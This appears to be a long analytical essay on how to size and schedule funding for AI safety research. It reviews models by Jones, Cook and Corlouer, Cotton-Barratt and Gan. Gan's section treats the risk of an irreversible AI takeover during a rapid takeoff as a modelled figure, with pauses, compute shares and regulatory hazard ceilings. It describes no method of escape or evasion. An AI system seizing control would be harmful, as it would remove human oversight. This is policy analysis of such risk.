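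A large funder lowers its own marginal returns as it spends. According to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, both organisations lowered the return they require from a grant after that 2026 gift. Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of AI safety, so it needs estimates of the return curves there over hundreds of millions of dollars.

Several large funders can do as well as a single one if returns diminish and each accounts for what the others have given. If returns have thresholds, the funders also need to coordinate. In the threshold example, two funders with $100 million each might both pay for B, and the second would add nothing. Together they could pay for A and B for $180 million and achieve four times as much.

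In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, Lewars (2026) nevertheless prefers two large funders to one twice the size, because a single funder's blind spots can leave good work unfunded. Lewars, who advises major donors and manages a fund, acknowledges that separate funders may pay for the same thing twice, and that a harmful project is more likely to find a backer when there are more funders. Funders who share their plans but make their own decisions would avoid much of the duplication and keep most of the benefit of independent judgment.

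### Advice for each shape

The table applies to agendas whose values are independent of each other. The advice in its last row holds under most shapes.

| Shape | Best split of $100 million (A:B) | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100:0 | Fund only the agenda whose next dollar achieves most |
| Logarithmic | 75:25 | Keep the same shares as total spending grows |
| Power-law, exponent 0.3 | 83:17 | Give A more than three times as much as B |
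| Power-law, exponent 0.5 | 90:10 | Favour A even more strongly |
| Saturating exponential, $50 million scale | 77:23 | Fund only A up to $55 million, then divide each extra dollar equally |
| S-shaped, half the value at $50 million | 100:0 | Fund only A until its curve has flattened, then start B with a large grant |
| Known thresholds of $120 million and $60 million | 0:60, with $40 million left over | Fund only what the budget can finish, or find a partner |
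| Unknown thresholds, wide range | 75:25 | Divide the money as if returns were logarithmic |
| Most of these shapes | More than half to A | Compare the agendas' value carefully, and count what other funders have already given |

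## How much should be spent, and when?

A funder needs only to compare research agendas with each other to divide a budget, but setting the budget's size also requires knowing how much risk a dollar removes and what that reduction is worth. Jones uses the Covid-19 pandemic as a benchmark. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, and many experts think AI will be at least that dangerous over the next decade.

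### The best total budget

In Jones's model, people give up part of their income for safety during a single period, and at the end of it a catastrophe either kills everyone or does not happen. They should keep spending until the last dollar buys only a dollar's worth of survival. That condition is

s/(1 − s) = η · R · V

where s is the share of income that goes to safety, η is the elasticity of risk with respect to spending, R is the remaining risk, and V is the value of a person's remaining life divided by consumption. With a life valued at $10 million and consumption of $56,000 a year, V is about 180. If η is 0.01 and R is 1 percent, people should spend about 1.8 percent of their income on safety.

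For the main results, Jones replaces the fixed elasticity with a saturating exponential that has a risk floor. In the baseline, the risk is 1 percent without any spending, research can remove at most half of it, and the danger is ten years away. Jones also assumes, without citing evidence, that spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. The best budget is then 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

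The table shows how the answer depends on the assumed effectiveness. The top and bottom rows come from applying Jones's equation to values the paper does not report separately.

| Removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | Best spending, share of GDP each year | Removable risk that this spending removes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Nothing | None |
| 20% | 7.2% | 15% |
| 50% | 15.8% | 67% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 87% |
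| 99% | 6.9% | 96% |

Research that is too weak isn't worth funding, and very effective research needs only a small budget to remove most of the risk it can remove. The best budget is therefore largest when research is moderately effective, and a funder who learned that research worked better than expected might be right to spend less.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values. The best budget averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, usually because the risk was low or hard to reduce. When the simulations allowed starting risks of up to 10 percent instead of 2 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP, and the best budget was zero in only 13 percent of simulations.

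These budgets look too large for the assumptions behind them. In the baseline, the first hundredth of a percentage point of risk reduction costs Americans more than $800 billion but is worth only about $340 billion at Jones's own valuation of life. The March 2025 draft seems to mix two units. It compares a life worth 180 years of consumption with the loss of one year's consumption, although people would give up the 15.8 percent for ten years. If all ten years count, V is about 18, and the best budget is zero in the baseline and in every reported variation that values only people alive today.

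With that correction, the figures in the table apply to a starting risk of 10 percent instead of 1 percent. Many experts would find a risk that high plausible. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. At 5 percent, the corrected model recommends spending 8.3 percent of GDP a year.

The zero also comes partly from the assumed shape. If the elasticity were 0.01 at every level of spending, as on a power law, a V of 18 and a 1 percent risk would justify spending 0.18 percent of GDP. That is about $52 billion a year, or 28 times what Manifund's funders expect to give in 2026. On Jones's baseline exponential, the elasticity at today's spending is only about 0.0002, because spending has so far removed very little of the removable risk and one percent more would remove hardly any. The optimal spending can therefore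 be zero on the exponential even when a power law with the same risk and value of life would justify a large programme.

Lashkari, who discussed the paper at the conference where Jones presented it, questioned the 0.01. Lashkari also doubts the comparison with Covid, because the pandemic's deaths and the cost of limiting them were much easier to identify. Climate change may be a closer parallel, and the United States spends roughly 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP on it. Another objection is that the model treats safety spending and AI development as separate choices, while most proposals for reducing the risk would also change how companies develop AI. A rule that slows development means losing some of AI's benefits, and a research budget does not include that loss.

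Lashkari suggests two changes to the model. One is to let people learn about the danger as AI develops, which would turn a single choice into a series of choices. The other is to plan for the worst plausible risk function instead of an average one. This could raise the budget if the worst case is a high risk that research can reduce, but not if it is a risk that no research can reduce, because the money would be wasted.

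The case for spending more than governments do now does not depend on Jones's numbers. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley estimate that an American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies far more prevention, even if future generations count for nothing. Their $400 billion programme would lower the risk of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. If each life is valued at $10 million and the catastrophe would kill five people in nine, that reduction is worth about $1.9 trillion to Americans alone. The programme would still be worth funding at four times the cost, but this conclusion, like Jones's, depends on a judgment about how effective the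 spending would be.

### Spending over several years

Jones's model spreads the money evenly over the period, and crowding is a good reason to do so. If λ is 0.3, $10 billion spent evenly over five years produces 3.1 times as much knowledge as the same amount spent in one year.

Three things can tilt the schedule. Savings earn a return, r. Dangerous AI may arrive before the money is spent, with a chance d each year, after which research no longer helps. And a dollar may buy more research effort next year than it does today, by a factor g. If every unit of knowledge is equally valuable and does not affect the cost of finding more, the funder should multiply its spending each year by

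[(1 + r) · (1 − d) · g^λ]^(1/(1−λ))

| Assumptions | Yearly change in spending, λ = 0.3 | Yearly change in spending, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Savings earn 8.5% a year | Up 12% | Up 18% |
| The same, with a 15% yearly chance that AI arrives | Down 11% | Down 15% |
| The same, and a dollar buys twice as much effort each year | Up 20% | Up 70% |
| The same, and a dollar buys ten times as much effort each year | 2.4-fold rise | 8.5-fold rise |

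Stronger crowding (a lower λ) favors spreading spending more evenly over time. This is a reason to spend some of the money now, even when research is getting cheaper.

Crowding depends on what the whole field spends, so a small funder should concentrate its giving in the years when others give least. Suppose the field's yearly spending grows tenfold as new AI wealth reaches charities. If λ is 0.3, an extra dollar will then produce only a fifth as much knowledge as it does today. A donor who waits until then would need to grow the money fivefold to produce as much knowledge as by giving now, unless research becomes much cheaper.

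### A spending schedule from 2022

Cook and Corlouer made the most detailed attempt to calculate a spending schedule for AI safety. They imagined a funder who controls all the field's money, starts with $4 billion, and decides each year how much to spend on research and influence and how much to save. They concluded that funders should spend at least 5 percent of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35 percent. At the time, funders were spending at most 3 percent.

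The table gives their approximate best spending rates for 2022 to 2030, by how hard it is to make AGI safe and the median date of its arrival.

| Difficulty | AGI around 2030 | AGI around 2040 | AGI around 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

The gain from following these schedules varied widely. Compared with spending a constant 4 percent a year, the best schedule raised the model's score by 39 percent when difficulty was medium and AGI came early, but by less than 2 percent when difficulty was high and AGI came late.

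The bottom row shows the effect of the S-shaped chance of success. When safety is hard, the funder starts on the flat part of the curve, where a little more preparedness barely raises the chance of success. If AGI is probably decades away, the funder can save and reach the steep part later. Saving is pointless if AGI is close, because the money would still be unspent when AGI arrived. A funder with ten times the capital also spends a larger share of it each year, since the steep part is already within reach.

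Saving toward a threshold works only if there is enough time. Suppose a funder has $1 billion, needs $2 billion for a single large project, and earns 8.5 percent a year. The money doubles in about eight and a half years. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, the funder has only about a 41 percent chance of being able to start the project before it arrives. Finding a partner with another $1 billion would be much better than waiting.

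Cook was open about where the model's roughly 40 inputs came from, and Corlouer did not necessarily endorse their values. To estimate how quickly research goes out of date, Cook asked what fraction of current work on language models would still be useful if AGI did not come until 2050, and guessed 1 to 30 percent. That implies a loss of 3 to 12 percent a year, and the model uses 3. Cook got the $4 billion by adding up the wealth of the main donors in effective charity, $32.3 billion, and assuming that roughly 15 percent of it was meant for AI. More than half of the $32.3 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt the next month. The model leaves out this kind of risk, which a funder who plans to save for a decade has to consider.

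The economist Philip Trammell thought the approach broadly sound for someone who controls the whole field's budget, but found mistakes large enough to make the numbers unreliable. One concerned a "fire alarm", a final period in which funders know that AGI is near and spend heavily. The model can use a different exponent for research in this period than for earlier research, but the comparison between the two periods then depends on the unit of money. A grant buys more research with an exponent of 0.6 than with 0.3 if it is entered as 500,000 dollars, but less if it is entered as 0.5 million dollars. Cook replied that this error does not affect the main results, because they include no spending after an alarm.

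Trammell's other objection was that several funders do not behave like one. If each expects the others to pay, or changes its plans when they do, finding the best schedule becomes a problem in game theory, and Trammell's own work on that problem had reached different conclusions. This objection has become stronger since 2022, as Manifund's list has 13 funders and new fortunes are on the way. Cook and Corlouer's rates are best read as what one set of guesses implied. Their general point, that funders should spend faster when the deadline is nearer, holds under much simpler assumptions.

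### Why early deadlines deserve extra weight

When a funder doesn't know when dangerous AI will arrive, planning for the most likely date can be a mistake, as Cotton-Barratt (2015) explains in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. If AI arrives early, fewer people will have had time to work on safety, so with diminishing returns, extra work aimed at that case is worth more. If returns are logarithmic, the value of the next dollar spent on a case is the probability of that case divided by the total spending it will receive.

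Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20 percent chance that AI arrives soon, after the field has spent $5 billion, and an 80 percent chance that it arrives later, after $50 billion. If returns are logarithmic, the next dollar aimed at the early case is worth 2.5 times as much as one aimed at the late case, even though the early case is less likely. With square-root returns, it is worth only 0.8 times as much, because marginal value falls more slowly as spending grows.

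Cotton-Barratt compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving 20 to 70 years later, using estimates from a few colleagues. The early case was about a fifth as likely and would receive a tenth of the resources, but people in 2015 could see more clearly what work it needed. Extra work on it was therefore about three times as valuable. A second model assumed that work done now attracts more work in future. This favours the later case, which allows more time for growth, and made work on it about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two. Funders who now expect AGI within a few years have less time for growth than the second model assumes, so the argument for working on the early case is stronger for them.

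### Safety compute during a takeoff

AI companies face the same question of timing when they divide their computing power. Li Gan's two papers from November 2026 study a period of very rapid progress, or takeoff, and take their main numbers from *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group imagines an 18-month takeoff that begins with an AI that fully automates coding and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at virtually every mental task. It puts the risk of an irreversible AI takeover at 75 percent if the takeoff runs at full speed. The risk might fall to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. The group says it is highly uncertain and offers the figures "for the sake of example".

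In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan turns that example into a rate of learning. Gan treats the safety regime as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, during which the company does its usual amount of safety research and adds no compute. For the pause to lower the risk to 40 percent, each month of research must remove 8.3 percent of the remaining hazard. This rate depends on how the regime is interpreted.

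The rate also depends on the share of compute, s, that the company gives to safety. Gan assumes that 5 percent is usual and multiplies learning by

y = ½ + ½ · √(s/0.05)

Doubling the share therefore raises learning by only a fifth, and giving safety all of the compute multiplies it by just 2.7.

Because returns diminish so quickly, the schedule matters a great deal. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan compares ways of diverting extra compute from customers to safety. The three schedules below each take the same total from customers, about two months of the services they would receive at full speed.

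| Compute for safety | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout (full speed, no extra cost) | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| 25.8% at first, then 5% | 52% |
| More than a third at first, falling in steps to 5% by the halfway point | 51% |

Early research protects every later model, and three-quarters of the hazard comes in the second half of the capability gains. Using compute for research early also takes less away from customers, because the company's total compute doubles every six months and the first models are less useful to them.

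That last advantage comes from assuming that learning depends on the share of compute given to safety, not the amount. In the model, a company that gives safety a third of its chips in the first month learns as fast as one that gives it a third 18 months later, when there are eight times as many chips. Early spending would have a smaller advantage if safety research depends on running many large experiments. Gan notes that growing compute has no net effect on the timing if the part of learning that needs compute grows with the square root of the amount.

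### Promising both safety and speed

A regulator might want to promise both a ceiling on the monthly hazard and a limit on how far AI development falls behind, so that a rival country does not overtake. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* shows that nobody can guarantee both without knowing a lower bound on how productive safety research is.

In Gan's scenario, the final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month without any safety knowledge, while the ceiling is 0.049. Research must cut the hazard by a factor of 57, which takes about 5.8 halvings. If all compute goes to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The regulator allows 30 months, which covers the 18-month takeoff and 12 months of delay. If research productivity is below 57 percent of the fitted rate (17.2 divided by 30), no policy can meet the hazard ceiling within those 30 months.

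This is a minimum, because the calculation leaves no compute for developing AI. Gan also describes a policy that keeps both promises. The company first uses all its compute for safety research for 12 months. Its compute quadruples during that year, so it can then repeat the original 18 months of development with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. This works if productivity is at least 69 percent of the fitted rate. Between 57 and 69 percent, nobody knows whether a suitable policy exists.

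At the 69 percent level, the policy leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe. Customers receive nothing until the takeoff ends and lose 13 percent of the value of their services over five years. If the regulator can rule out any productivity below the fitted rate, a shorter learning period is enough and the loss falls to 4.1 percent. Better evidence about productivity is therefore valuable because it lets the regulator keep the same promise with a smaller loss to customers.

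The 57 percent minimum depends on how learning grows with compute. If the part of learning that uses compute grew in proportion to compute instead of its square root, giving safety all of the compute would multiply learning by 10.5, and the minimum would fall to about 15 percent of the fitted rate. If half of what researchers learn becomes useless as AI advances, the minimum productivity needed for the policy of learning first rises above the fitted rate.

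### The case for waiting

The main argument against spending early is that AI systems may soon do much more safety research for the same money. The AI Futures Project argues that time is most valuable late in a takeoff, when companies have smarter AIs to help with alignment and governance. It criticises rules that limit capability research to a fixed share of compute, because the time these rules gain comes mostly at low levels of capability.

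Gan tests the argument by moving a 12-month pause to different points in the takeoff. During the pause, the company shifts its compute for capability research to safety. If the productivity of safety research stays constant, the best time to pause is immediately, which lowers the risk from 75 to 15 percent. Pausing immediately is still best if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff. If half of the early knowledge also goes out of date, the best time to pause is after about nine months, but this lowers the risk only slightly more than an immediate pause does, to 27 percent rather than 30 percent.

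Waiting has drawbacks that smarter assistants may not make up for. A company that pauses late is already running a dangerous model and has already been exposed to much of the hazard that new knowledge could have prevented. A late pause also cannot undo a month in which the hazard exceeded the regulator's ceiling.

These results depend heavily on the assumed threefold rise in productivity. In Gan's other paper, giving safety a growing share of compute relative to customers could make sense only if productivity rose more than 3.2-fold over the takeoff. The reported cost of an hour of research has already fallen 37-fold in some experiments that used AI agents. That figure doesn't measure progress in safety, and the cost of work that people must check has fallen much less. But a rise of more than threefold is easy to imagine, at least for problems with a reliable score, so Gan's case for early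 research is weakest for those problems.

Funders can put off work that AI agents will soon do cheaply, especially if it consists of many small experiments with automatic scores. They should start now on work that has to be done before the agents are useful, including building trustworthy tests, training people who can check the results, and negotiating access to frontier models. All of these take years, so funding that arrives in the last six months will be too late.

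The rest of the decision is how much to hold in reserve. Cook and Corlouer found that being able to spend a tenth of the fund in a six-month fire alarm raised their score by 36 percent, but that result comes from the part of their model affected by Trammell's correction about units. In a simpler comparison, one funder spends $10 billion evenly over five years, and another saves the same amount for the final six months. Both benefit if research becomes cheaper in those six months, because the first funder is still spending then. If λ is 0.5, the second funder does better only if a dollar buys more than about 17 times as much research effort in those six months as before. If λ is 0.3, it has to buy about 1,500 times as much. A 37-fold fall in the cost of research would therefore favour waiting if λ is 0.5 and steady spending if λ is 0.3.
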